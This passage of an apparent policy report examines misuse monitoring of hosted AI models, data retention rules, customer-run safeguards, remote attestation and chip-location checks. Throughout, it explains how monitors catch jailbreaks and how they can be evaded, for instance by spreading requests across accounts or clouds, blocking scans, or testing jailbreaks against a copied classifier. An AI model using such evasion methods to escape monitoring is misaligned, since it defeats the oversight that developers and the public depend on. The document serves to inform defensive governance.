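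A company needs the full text of prompts when its classifier misses an attack. A new kind of jailbreak may get a low score, so counting high scores won't reveal it. If the company learns of the technique a week later, it can search for it only in prompts that still exist. Reviewers also need to see what the user wrote to decide whether an alert is genuine.

### Sorting real alerts from false ones

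Most alerts are false even when a classifier is very accurate, because malicious requests are so rare. Take a service that receives a million requests, of which 10 are malicious. Its classifier detects 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones:

$$10\times0.95=9.5\ \text{real alerts}\qquad 999{,}990\times0.001\approx1{,}000\ \text{false alerts}$$

About 1,000 of the 1,010 alerts are false, so each alert has a less than 1% chance of being real. Perfect detection would add only half a real alert. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, but ten out of eleven alerts would still be false. At five minutes per alert, one person would need about two working weeks to read all 1,010.

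Records of earlier alerts make this much easier. Suppose the million requests come from 100,000 accounts that send ten each, and one account sends all the malicious ones. If false alarms are random, only four or five honest accounts will trigger two alerts, and probably none will trigger three. The attacker will trigger nine or ten. A reviewer who looks only at accounts with at least three alerts would almost certainly find just the attacker's.

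Real false alarms are less random than this. A security company that tests its own software may trigger the classifier all day. An attacker can open ten accounts, or divide ten requests among four clouds so that each receives only two or three. Whoever handles such cases needs the records, some knowledge of the customer's business and the authority to restrict the account.

### Who monitors on each host

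The table shows the usual arrangements, before any special terms a customer negotiates. The entries for dedicated capacity are the least certain, because contracts for those sites can differ.

| Hosting arrangement | Who runs the classifier | Who keeps the records | Who reads a flagged case | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service (Fable 5 on Claude Platform) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer, if Anthropic takes action |
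| Model offered through a third-party cloud (Fable 5 on Bedrock) | AWS | AWS | AWS reviewers | The customer, if AWS has questions |
| Capacity dedicated to one customer (AI Factories) | AWS's automated checks, on site | Customer's site | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Customer's own or disconnected machines | Customer, if it installs one | Customer, if it keeps any | Customer | Nobody outside |
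| Downloaded open weights | Customer, if it installs one | Customer, if it keeps any | Customer | Nobody outside |

Monitoring can vary between models on the same cloud. On Bedrock, AWS stores all traffic to Fable 5 for up to 30 days, runs automated checks on it and may have its staff read what those checks flag. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS stores only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days. It exempts gpt-oss-120b from this storage rule, perhaps because users can avoid monitoring by downloading that model. AWS does not share any of the stored content with the models' developers.

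AWS's *Data retention* describes the human review more broadly, saying that AWS may review any Fable 5 request. A customer with confidential data should ask AWS which description applies. The customer can also limit review to a single Bedrock project and run Fable 5 only there. With older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, nothing is stored for review, whatever the setting.

Microsoft has two arrangements on its Foundry platform. For the models it sells directly, including OpenAI's, Microsoft filters prompts and answers in real time and separately looks for recurring abuse. When it finds signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers. AI models review the sample first, and Microsoft employees then review it if necessary. These employees need a manager's approval to access it, and they work in the European Economic Area if the model is deployed there. OpenAI does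 not receive the content.

Some large customers can apply to turn off the storage and human review. Automated review can continue, and if it finds severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the account or ask the customer to accept human review again. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers.

Claude works differently on Foundry. According to Microsoft's launch announcement, Anthropic runs the inference there and is the data processor, the company that handles data on the customer's behalf. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that automated safeguards could send flagged content to Anthropic's staff even if the customer chose the "Hosted on Azure" option. It quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Anthropic's models on Foundry because of how they handle data. For monitoring, Claude on Foundry is closer to Anthropic's own service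 than to Bedrock.

Google keeps the stored Fable 5 traffic from its platform in its own cloud. According to Google's documentation, the company may log prompts to its own Gemini models when its classifiers detect suspicious activity, and authorised employees may read those prompts and contact the customer.

### The retention rule of June 2026

Many companies had avoided such reviews through zero data retention, an agreement that the host will not store prompts and outputs after answering a request. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended this option for its new "Covered Models", which it considers capable enough to need extra safeguards. The first were Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic required every platform to keep prompts and outputs from these models for at least 30 days. Nothing changed for accounts that already stored data, but customers with zero data retention had to turn storage on or do without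 the models. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years.

The change was largest on Bedrock, where customers had to let AWS share their Fable 5 traffic with Anthropic, whose staff could review it. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that this removed Bedrock's main advantage, its neutral position between customers and model developers.

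InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) also criticised how AWS introduced the change. AWS released the data-sharing option at the same time as the models, without notifying customers' security teams. Customers could block the option across a whole company, but AWS described this control only in a subsection of the documentation. AWS recorded changes to the setting under a new log source, so alarms that watched the usual Bedrock logs would have missed them.

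AWS later ended the sharing. By late July, Anthropic's documentation said that stored Bedrock data remained with AWS. This addressed the complaint about data leaving AWS, but customers still had to accept that their data would be stored.

#### The case against storing the data

Lawyers, hospitals and banks have legal duties that depend on who can see their data. US health privacy law, for example, requires a hospital to have a contract with any outside company that handles its patient records. A hospital might have one with AWS but not with Anthropic. When companies add another company that handles data, they may also have to tell their customers and then change their contracts. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many companies objected less to human review than to having outsiders do it, because their own staff were already cleared to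 read privileged legal material or reports on drug safety.

Any stored record can also be stolen or demanded by a court. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* (2026) reports that a court in the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never kept their data. European customers also worried about the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets the authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad.

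Customers also don't know exactly what will cause a person to read their prompts. According to the same article, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published its criteria for calling a request unsafe. It also reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its secret questions.

Anthropic replies that it cannot detect attacks spread over many sessions and accounts if it deletes each request immediately. It says it does not use the stored data for training, that only a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and that a tamper-proof log records each time they do. The need to detect these attacks is a good reason to keep some data for some time, but it doesn't explain why the period should be 30 days. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic has not tried to justify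 that number. A shorter period would expose less data but make it easier for an attacker to avoid detection by working slowly.

Anthropic also knew that the rule could drive customers away. According to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the company wrote in a report that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, and OpenAI did not.

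### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had developed with more than 100 customers and the three large cloud companies. The records still exist for 30 days, but the customer can keep them in its own cloud account. The process has five steps:

1. The real-time classifiers check the request as before.
2. The service moves the prompt and answer to the customer's storage, encrypted with a key that the customer controls, and promptly deletes its temporary copy.
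3. Monitoring software scans the stored traffic for patterns, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or signs of stolen credentials. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs this software in its own environment. Metz reports that it does so in occasional 15-minute scans.
4. If the software finds a possible problem, it creates a "Safety Case". This lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged conversations, but contains none of their text. The customer can send it straight to its existing security alarm system.
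5. The customer's security team reads the conversations, decides what to do and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic receives an alert too, but cannot open the conversations.

The customer therefore takes over sorting the alerts, and needs enough trained staff to do it. It can often do this better than Anthropic. A bank's security team can ask an employee why an account requested a program that breaks into a database, and may learn within minutes that it was for an authorised test. If someone has stolen a login or an AI agent has exceeded its instructions, the bank is a victim and has a strong reason to investigate properly.

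The system is much weaker when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the alerts go to the organisation under suspicion. Anthropic can see that a case exists and ask about it, but it has no text to check the answer against. The customer also controls the encryption key, so it could presumably block the scans, which Anthropic would have to treat as a warning sign. Anthropic would still know more about such a customer's use than it does about the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov, where it cannot see even the risk scores.

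EFS also doesn't settle every privacy concern. It keeps people away from the data, but *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that the monitoring software still has to decrypt conversations to scan them, wherever they are. As of September, Anthropic had published few details of how this would work and no independent audit. Running the monitor inside protected hardware could offer stronger evidence of what the software does with the text.

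#### The interim exemption and the rollout

Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention. According to Anthropic, this exemption covers their own internal business applications, and some companies that build products on Claude can extend it to their business customers. Anthropic can withdraw the exemption, for example after misuse.

This left a gap in the monitoring that Anthropic had called necessary in June. The company may have reasoned that large, well-known customers were unlikely to plan an attack. But their credentials are valuable to thieves, and Anthropic had given stolen credentials as a reason for storing data.

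Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that EFS opened as a public beta on 23 November, after private tests with Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe. At the start of December it covered Claude Platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud, but not yet Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic does not charge for it, though customers pay their cloud company for storage. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options that a customer has to turn on individually.

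The exemption on Bedrock runs until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will again store all Fable traffic from these customers for up to 30 days. An eligible customer that wants the records in its own account should set up the storage, the key and the review team before then. Other customers remain under the June rule, which by November covered six models, three of them generally available.

### OpenAI's arrangement for business customers

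OpenAI confirmed in August 2026 that approved business customers could use its most capable models with zero data retention. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which would look for misuse spread over many requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The records would be on the customer's servers, or encrypted on OpenAI's servers with keys that its staff do not have. The software would report only a label for the type of activity.

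The two designs are very similar, and both depend on software that can read text the company's own employees cannot. They differ mainly in how the companies introduced them. OpenAI kept zero data retention while it developed the new system, whereas Anthropic first withdrew zero data retention, met resistance and then restored it temporarily for some customers. OpenAI's customers had less disruption, but OpenAI presumably had less information about slow or divided attacks in the meantime.

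On Bedrock, AWS keeps only flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models but all traffic for Fable 5. OpenAI's rule affects far fewer honest users. But if its classifier misses a new jailbreak, AWS can't find it later because it hasn't kept the prompt.

OpenAI promised to publish a technical paper on Private Safety Processing in September. It is also testing private inference, which, according to Metz, hides prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its models process them. If that works, OpenAI will need a monitor that runs inside the hidden environment, since nobody outside it could see the text.

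### Disconnected machines and open weights

An outside company cannot monitor a model that runs on a disconnected machine. The developer can supply a classifier with the model, but the customer controls whether it stays on, and someone has to carry any alerts out of the building. The developer also cannot compare the customer's traffic with attacks elsewhere. If criminals develop a new jailbreak, a cloud company can search its stored prompts for it and update its classifiers the same day, while a disconnected customer has to wait for someone to deliver the update.

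An open-weight model may have no organisation monitoring it. If the user rents a server, the compute provider may be able to infer from usage data that the server is running inference, but not what the model writes. Researchers can measure only the part of this activity that users have accidentally exposed to the internet.

Most of these measurements concern Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. By default, it accepts requests only from the same computer and requires no password, so an owner who opens it to the internet lets anyone use the model. In *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers*, Cisco Talos (2025) used a search engine for internet-connected devices to find more than 1,100 exposed Ollama servers. About a fifth of them had a model ready to answer.

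*Silent Brothers* (2026), a much larger survey by the security groups SentinelLABS and Censys, found about 175,000 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Roughly 23,000 of these accounted for most of the observations, so many of the others were probably online only briefly. Nearly half the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model operate other software if the owner has connected any. At least 201 used prompt templates that removed the model's safety instructions.

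These figures show how many models run without outside monitoring, but not how much harm they do. A host with no safety instructions may belong to a novelist or a security researcher. The surveys also miss every model behind a firewall, where a careful criminal would keep one. Criminals who have no hardware of their own can still use exposed hosts. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Pillar Security, 2026) reports about 35,000 attack sessions on decoy AI servers and describes a group that resold access to other people's systems. In such a case, the machine's owner may be the only person who can notice the misuse.

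An organisation that runs its own model therefore has to do all the monitoring itself. It should require every user to log in, since otherwise reviewers cannot tell from the logs who sent a request. It can run an open-weight classifier such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard beside the main model, and keep the prompts for a fixed period under a key that ordinary administrators do not hold. Anthropic gives similar advice to Bedrock customers, who can store prompts in their own account and set up an internal team to review flagged ones. The reviewers should not work for the department that uses the model, and they need to be able to suspend a user without that department's consent.

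## Proving what runs on a machine: remote attestation

A customer of a cloud service usually has to trust the host about which model is running and whether its safety classifiers are on. A developer whose weights are in another company's building also cannot see what the host does with them. Remote attestation replaces some of this trust with a signed report from the hardware, which a distant party can use to check which software a machine has loaded.

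The attestation report is most useful together with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or alter by ordinary means. In a common design, the processor encrypts the data the protected area writes to memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only unreadable data. The hardware also switches off debugging tools that would let someone watch the program run. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed specially written software. Newer ones can run ordinary programs because they protect a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that cloud companies rent out.

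### From the chip's key to the model's weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a developer could run a model on another company's machines without letting that company copy the weights. The process starts in the chip factory. The paper is a reference design by a security company and a model developer, and it contains no claim that Claude already runs this way.

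The manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret key that cannot be read out. It issues certificates, which are signed statements that link the chip's key to the manufacturer's own. Anyone can follow the chain of certificates from the chip's key back to the manufacturer. Without these certificates, a signature on a report would show only that somebody had a key.

When the machine starts, it measures each layer of software before running it. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. The chip combines each new hash with the value already in a special register:

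$$r_{\text{new}}=H\big(r_{\text{old}}\,\|\,H(\text{next layer})\big)$$

Here *H* is the hash function and ∥ joins two values. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. If an administrator replaces the core of the operating system with a version that copies the weights to a disk, that version's hash enters the register before it starts, and nothing it does later can restore the expected value.

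The verifier (the party doing the checking) then sends the machine a new random number. The chip puts this number and the register's value into a report and signs it. Without the random number, a dishonest host could record a good report while the machine was running approved software, then install different software and resend the old report. The report also contains a public encryption key that the protected area has just created. Only the protected area has the matching private key.

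The verifier checks the signature, the certificates and the random number, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. It must also reject a protected area running in debug mode, which lets an administrator watch the program.

The approved values are only as reliable as the process that produced them. Someone has to read the source code and confirm that the finished program came from it. If the developer builds the program alone, the host and customers can't be sure that it doesn't leak their data, and the developer can't be sure of that if the host builds it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one solution, a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same code and gets exactly the same file. The other parties can then discard their copies and use the published one.

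The verifier releases the key to the weights only after these checks. The weights are encrypted, so they can be kept in ordinary cloud storage. A key management service encrypts the weights' key with the public key from the report and sends it to the machine. The host passes the encrypted key to the protected area but cannot decrypt it. The protected area decrypts the key, uses it to decrypt the weights, and starts the model.

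In this design, the program inside the protected area is a loader that works with many models. It contains no secrets, so anyone can inspect it. But the machine measures the loader before the weights arrive, so the basic report doesn't identify the model. A customer who wants to know which model is running needs a loader that also hashes the weights and adds the result to a signed report.

#### Where to keep the key

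The key management service is easiest to run in the host's own cloud, which may already support attestation. But an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account there can change the rule for releasing keys and decrypt the weights without using a protected area. The host could do the same, since it runs the service.

A developer can avoid this by running the key service on its own machines, but it then has to write the code that checks attestation reports, and a mistake in that code could let a false report through. A third option is to create the key inside the protected area and never let it leave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the research institute RAND effectively requires this for the models whose theft would be most dangerous. This option is hard to build because some protected areas lose the contents of their memory when they restart.

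The developer also has to remove flawed versions from the list of approved software quickly, even if this stops customers who haven't updated from running the model. Suppose researchers find a flaw in version 3 of the loader, and the developer releases version 4 but leaves version 3 on the list. An attacker can start version 3, pass attestation without faking anything, and use the flaw to take the weights.

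### Extending the protection to accelerators

A large model runs mostly on accelerators, which are separate devices with their own memory. If the protected area covers only the main processor, the weights and prompts lose its protection once they move to the accelerator.

Some accelerators have a protected area of their own. Nvidia's H100, for example, has a unique identity and measures its own firmware, the basic software built into the device. The program on the main processor requests a report from the accelerator and can combine it with its own report so that a customer can check both together. The processor and accelerator then set up an encrypted connection, so someone who taps the wires between them sees only encrypted data.

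The data can also stay encrypted until it reaches the accelerator, which decrypts it. The main processor then only passes on data it cannot read, so its software needs no protected area. If the accelerator does not support this, the host can attach it to the processor's protected area and block other programs from using it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this last method is "not airtight", because the data travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

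The largest models need many accelerators, and the links between accelerators also need protection. The design in *Confidential Inference Systems* does not cover these links. Nvidia has advertised encrypted links for its later chips. A customer should still check that the supplier's report covers every accelerator that handles the model, since one unprotected device would be enough to expose it.

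Published hardware attacks have weakened the guarantees of trusted execution environments against someone with physical access to the machine. Intel and AMD have generally replied that their products are not designed to prevent such attacks. That answer is reasonable for a guarded cloud data centre, but much less reassuring for an AI Factory, where the machines holding Anthropic's weights are in the customer's building.

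### Attestation in a commercial service

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to answer AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Gloria Z (2026), who wrote *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists it among several systems already in production, along with others from WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil.

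In these systems, the user's device verifies the server's report and then sets up an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area, so the company cannot read the request on the way. The company also has to publish its software or keep a public log of approved versions. Otherwise the device could confirm which program the server was running, but nobody outside the company would know what that program did.

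The public log benefits iPhone owners, though few will ever inspect server software themselves, because researchers can inspect it and the phone sends its data only to servers whose software is in the log. To run a version that saved conversations, Apple would have to list that version where outsiders could find it.

But Apple designed the original system's chips, wrote its software and operated its servers, so users still rely on Apple at every level, including for the keys in the chips. Attestation makes it much harder for Apple to change the software secretly, but it can't protect users from a flaw Apple has built into the hardware.

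### Attestable Audits

Attestation can also link a running model to an earlier safety test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system for a developer that won't reveal its weights and an auditor that won't reveal its test questions. The auditor has good reason to keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. The system has three steps:

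1. If the model is too large for the protected area, software inside it makes a quantised copy. The hardware signs a statement that links the hash of the copy to the hash of the original.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation report and send in their files, encrypted. The protected area runs the test and publishes only the overall score. A signed statement in a public log links this score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.
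3. When a user wants to use the model, a new protected area loads it and stops if the hash differs from the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed record that links the model, the score, the prompt and the answer.

The prototype ran a 4-bit quantised copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B inside AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, which had to use CPUs instead of GPUs. The researchers gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summaries and toxic conversations. They ran the same tests on unprotected CPUs, and with an unquantised copy on a GPU.

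| | Protected area, 4 cores | Unprotected, 4 cores | Unprotected, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Correct answers, general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The protection itself slowed the model by only about 10% compared with the same number of unprotected cores. The price per token more than doubled, mainly because the protected area needed a machine twice as large. Most of the remaining cost comes from not using a GPU. The protected version was about 110 times slower than the GPU and 48 times as expensive. The paper's text gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but in its results that figure matches the unprotected four-core machine.

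At 1.84 tokens per second, a 300-token answer takes almost three minutes, which is too slow for a chat service but tolerable for an overnight audit. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with built-in protection to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference, but they did not build one. They attribute the lower accuracy to the 4-bit copy and its shorter context (the amount of text the model can take in at once). The difference in toxic answers, 12 against 13 out of 500, could easily be due to chance.

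With the complete system, a user could verify that an answer came from the same model that received the published score, without seeing the weights or the test questions. If the answer was harmful, the user could show the signed record to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something. The record would also reveal honest mistakes, such as a developer deploying the wrong version.

The user still has to trust AWS, which both designed the protection and runs the machines. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each user can choose which report to believe. But each additional system also holds the secret weights and questions, and an attacker who breaks any one of them gets both.

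Another weakness is that the design allows a developer to audit a quantised copy and deploy the full model, treating the copy's score as an approximation of the full model's. Quantisation can sharply reduce a model's refusals while its quality stays the same, as the comparisons of 4-bit copies showed, so a score for one version is poor evidence about the other. A regulator that adopts this system should require developers to audit the version they serve.

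### When the host cannot see misuse

Encrypted memory hides prompts from administrators, but it can also hide them from the people who look for misuse, depending on where the prompts are decrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the secrecy of the weights and the secrecy of the prompts as separate goals. A host can decrypt each prompt, check it with a classifier and then pass it to a protected area that contains the weights. This keeps the developer's weights secret and lets the host monitor use as before.

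If the prompt is decrypted only inside the protected area, the host can see that a request arrived and roughly how long it was, but can't read it. The host therefore can't run its own classifier on the text or search earlier prompts for a newly discovered jailbreak. This gives all customers much stronger privacy, including any who are planning an attack.

Gloria Z argues that society can protect privacy and still prevent misuse by running the monitor inside the protected area. The monitor's filters, access rules and log would be part of the measured software. If the host removed a filter, the measurement would change and the key service would no longer release the weights. Users could check the same report to confirm that the monitor was the published one. OpenAI's planned Private Safety Processing, which would report only a label for suspicious activity, has a similar aim.

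One objection is that the same hardware can prove that a service runs a monitor that spies on people. A government could require every service to run a program that copies all conversations about a protest to the police, then use attestation to help find services that had removed it. Gloria Z considers the loss of privacy in the name of AI governance one of the worst possible outcomes. Publishing the monitor's code would reveal such a program, but this only helps users who can switch to another service. Developers also have a reason to keep a classifier secret, because an attacker with a copy could test jailbreaks against it in private until one worked.

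The monitor's false alarms are a more practical problem, because nearly all alerts are false when malicious requests are rare. People usually need to read the flagged conversations to find the real threats, but a strictly private monitor would give them only labels. If it releases the text to reviewers, many honest users lose their privacy. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards reduces this harm by letting the customer's own staff, such as a bank's security team, read the conversations. Consumer services have no equivalent, so they would have to rely more on automatic blocking.

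This arrangement also gives chip manufacturers a great deal of power. A manufacturer could misuse its signing keys to certify a fake device, and a government might force it to do so. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders have no good way to inspect the hardware. Countries that buy foreign chips already worry about this. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked* reports that in 2025 the Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia to ask whether its H20 chips allowed hidden access. The company denied that its chips contained backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

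For an ordinary business, putting the monitor inside is still better than having no monitor or letting the host read everything, as long as an independent expert can inspect the code. It is a much weaker basis for an agreement between rival countries, because each would have to trust chips it could not fully examine.

### Checking where a chip is

Proving what a chip is running does not prove where it is. A smuggled accelerator can have a genuine key and run approved software, so its attestation report may look exactly like a legal accelerator's.

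The usual location check measures how long a reply takes. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, so for a reply time *t* and signal speed *v*, the chip's distance *d* from the server satisfies

$$d\le\frac{v\,t}{2}$$

Light travels about 300,000 km per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the device is at most about 1,500 km away. Light is slower in optical fibre, at about 200,000 km per second, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The chip must sign its reply because another computer close to the server could otherwise answer in the chip's place.

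Suppose a server in Singapore gets a signed reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds. The chip could be in Malaysia or much of Indonesia, but not on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 km away. A reply after 40 milliseconds would not prove that the chip was in China, because a busy network or a slow program could have caused the delay. The operator can add delay to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make the signal faster.

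Using several servers in different places can narrow the area where the machine might be. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a small unexplained delay makes the result much less precise. The method can usually show whether a machine is in Singapore or Shanghai, but not which of two neighbouring buildings it is in.

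#### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its location software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a tool for managing data centres. The customer installs a program that collects data such as temperature, power use and network delay. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, which relays a report by The Register, explains that the software signs this data with a certificate that Nvidia built into the GPU, and that Nvidia's attestation server then checks it. According to Converge Digest, Nvidia has published the program's source code, so operators can see what it collects.

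Nvidia's monitoring software was voluntary at first. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to stop smuggling, since operators could decline to install it. Nvidia designed it only to observe chips, so it cannot switch them off.

Nvidia made the software harder to refuse in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to join the system to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require all "neoclouds", or specialist AI cloud companies, outside the United States to use the software. Nvidia would use it to verify chips' identities and locations during inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia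 To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes what the requirement means for Nvidia's partners.

The software covered more than 100,000 GPUs at that time. But Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, disclosed no penalties for refusing. A smuggler can also leave a stolen chip disconnected from Nvidia's servers, so the system will work only if somebody investigates when a registered chip stops reporting. Nvidia says it will also continue physical inspections.

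#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make the US government require some protection against smuggling for advanced chips sent abroad. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. It is one of the three bills that congressional leaders later agreed to add to the annual defence bill. The last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. In early December the Act was likely to become law, but Congress still had to pass the defence bill.

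The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the Act becomes law to impose the requirement. The department could choose physical measures, such as periodic inspections of the places where the chips are supposed to be, instead of software that reports a chip's location. Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal expertise, sensibly argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections should be random, because an operator who knows the date can move chips in or out beforehand.

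In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this, but its own software makes it hard to defend a general claim that tracking is infeasible.

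A CSET study in September found that checks based on signal delay were the most effective and economical option, according to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*. These checks give a warning only after a chip has moved, and stopping the chip would take another mechanism, such as an expiring licence.

### What attestation does not establish

A valid report is narrow evidence. It supports none of the following conclusions:

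- **The model is safe.** A model with its refusals removed has a hash like any other. The compiler fault that made Claude choose wrong words in 2025 could also have passed attestation, because it was in software that Anthropic had chosen to run. Customers can use attestation instead of a statistical test of which model is running, but they still need to test its behaviour.
- **The user is entitled to the model.** Attestation identifies a machine and its software. Someone with a stolen login can send requests to a perfectly genuine server.
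- **No copy runs elsewhere.** The weights existed before the developer encrypted them, and an old backup or an earlier theft may have left another copy. The report covers only the machine that sent it.
- **Nothing has gone wrong since the machine started.** The measurements usually describe the software at launch. If an attacker later exploits a bug in the approved program, they may stay the same.
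- **The data stays inside.** Gloria Z gives the example of a personal assistant that runs in a protected area on AWS but sends its prompts to Claude. AWS can't read them in the protected area, but Anthropic receives them.

### What it adds in each hosting arrangement

The value of attestation depends on who needs protection from whom. The table describes what a well-designed system could do, and most services offer less.

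| Hosting arrangement | What attestation could add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Users can check that the developer runs the software it has published | Users must trust the chip maker, which may be the developer |
| Model offered through a third-party cloud | The developer can hide its weights from the host, and customers can check which model is running | The host may control the key service or make the hardware |
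| Capacity dedicated to one customer | The developer can hide its weights from the customer that owns the building | The customer may be able to reach the machines |
| Customer's own or disconnected machines | The developer can check a machine before it releases the key | Without a connection, the key service must be on site, outside the developer's control |
| Downloaded open weights | People who use someone else's server can check which file it has loaded | The developer has no key to withhold |

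Attestation is most useful to a developer when its weights are valuable and someone else runs the machines. A company that runs an open-weight model for its own staff gains much less, since it already controls the software and has no secret weights to protect. It could get most of the benefit by checking that the downloaded file's hash matches the one the developer published.

### Questions for a supplier

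Suppliers may use the term "confidential computing" for anything from encrypted memory to a complete system that releases keys after attestation. A customer should therefore ask for specific written answers about what the product does, and have a technical expert verify at least one attestation report.

1. **What does the signed report cover?** It should include every accelerator and the hash of the weights. If the supplier promises a classifier or a particular prompt template, the report should cover those too.
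2. **Can we send our own random number and check the signature ourselves?** A web page with a green tick shows only that the supplier says the check passed.
3. **Who makes the hardware, and who runs it?** If one company does both, ask for an independent review of the design. AWS, for example, commissioned the security firm NCC Group to examine its Nitro system.
4. **Who decides which software is approved?** An outside expert should be able to read the code and rebuild it to get the same measurements. The contract should also say how quickly the supplier withdraws a version with a known flaw.
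5. **Who can change the rules for releasing keys?** No single administrator should be able to do it alone. Every release and every change should leave a record that the developer can inspect.
6. **Where are our prompts decrypted?** If this happens before they reach the protected area, the host can read them, whatever protection the weights have.
7. **Who looks for misuse, and what can they see?** The supplier should list any text, labels or account details that leave the protected area, and say who receives them.
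8. **Who can physically reach the machines?** Ask whether the manufacturer's security promises cover such a person. If they don't, the site needs locks, cameras and guards that the supplier can describe.
9. **What happens if the attestation or key service fails?** Machines that are already running may continue, but a machine that restarts during the outage may be unable to load the model. The supplier should say how long such an outage could last and whether it has tested a backup.

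## Withdrawing access to a customer, a region or a model

Attestation lets a developer withhold its decryption key from a machine it doesn't trust. Withdrawing access from a customer who already has it is harder, because the developer has to stop the misuse without cutting off honest people who share the same account, cloud or chip.

### The measures, from narrow to broad

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a plan for models that turn out to be dangerous after release. It sorts the possible measures into five groups, which a developer can combine: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its features or capabilities, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, political groups use AI agents to destabilise a small country. The model's developer cuts the number of prompts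 allowed per hour for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services.

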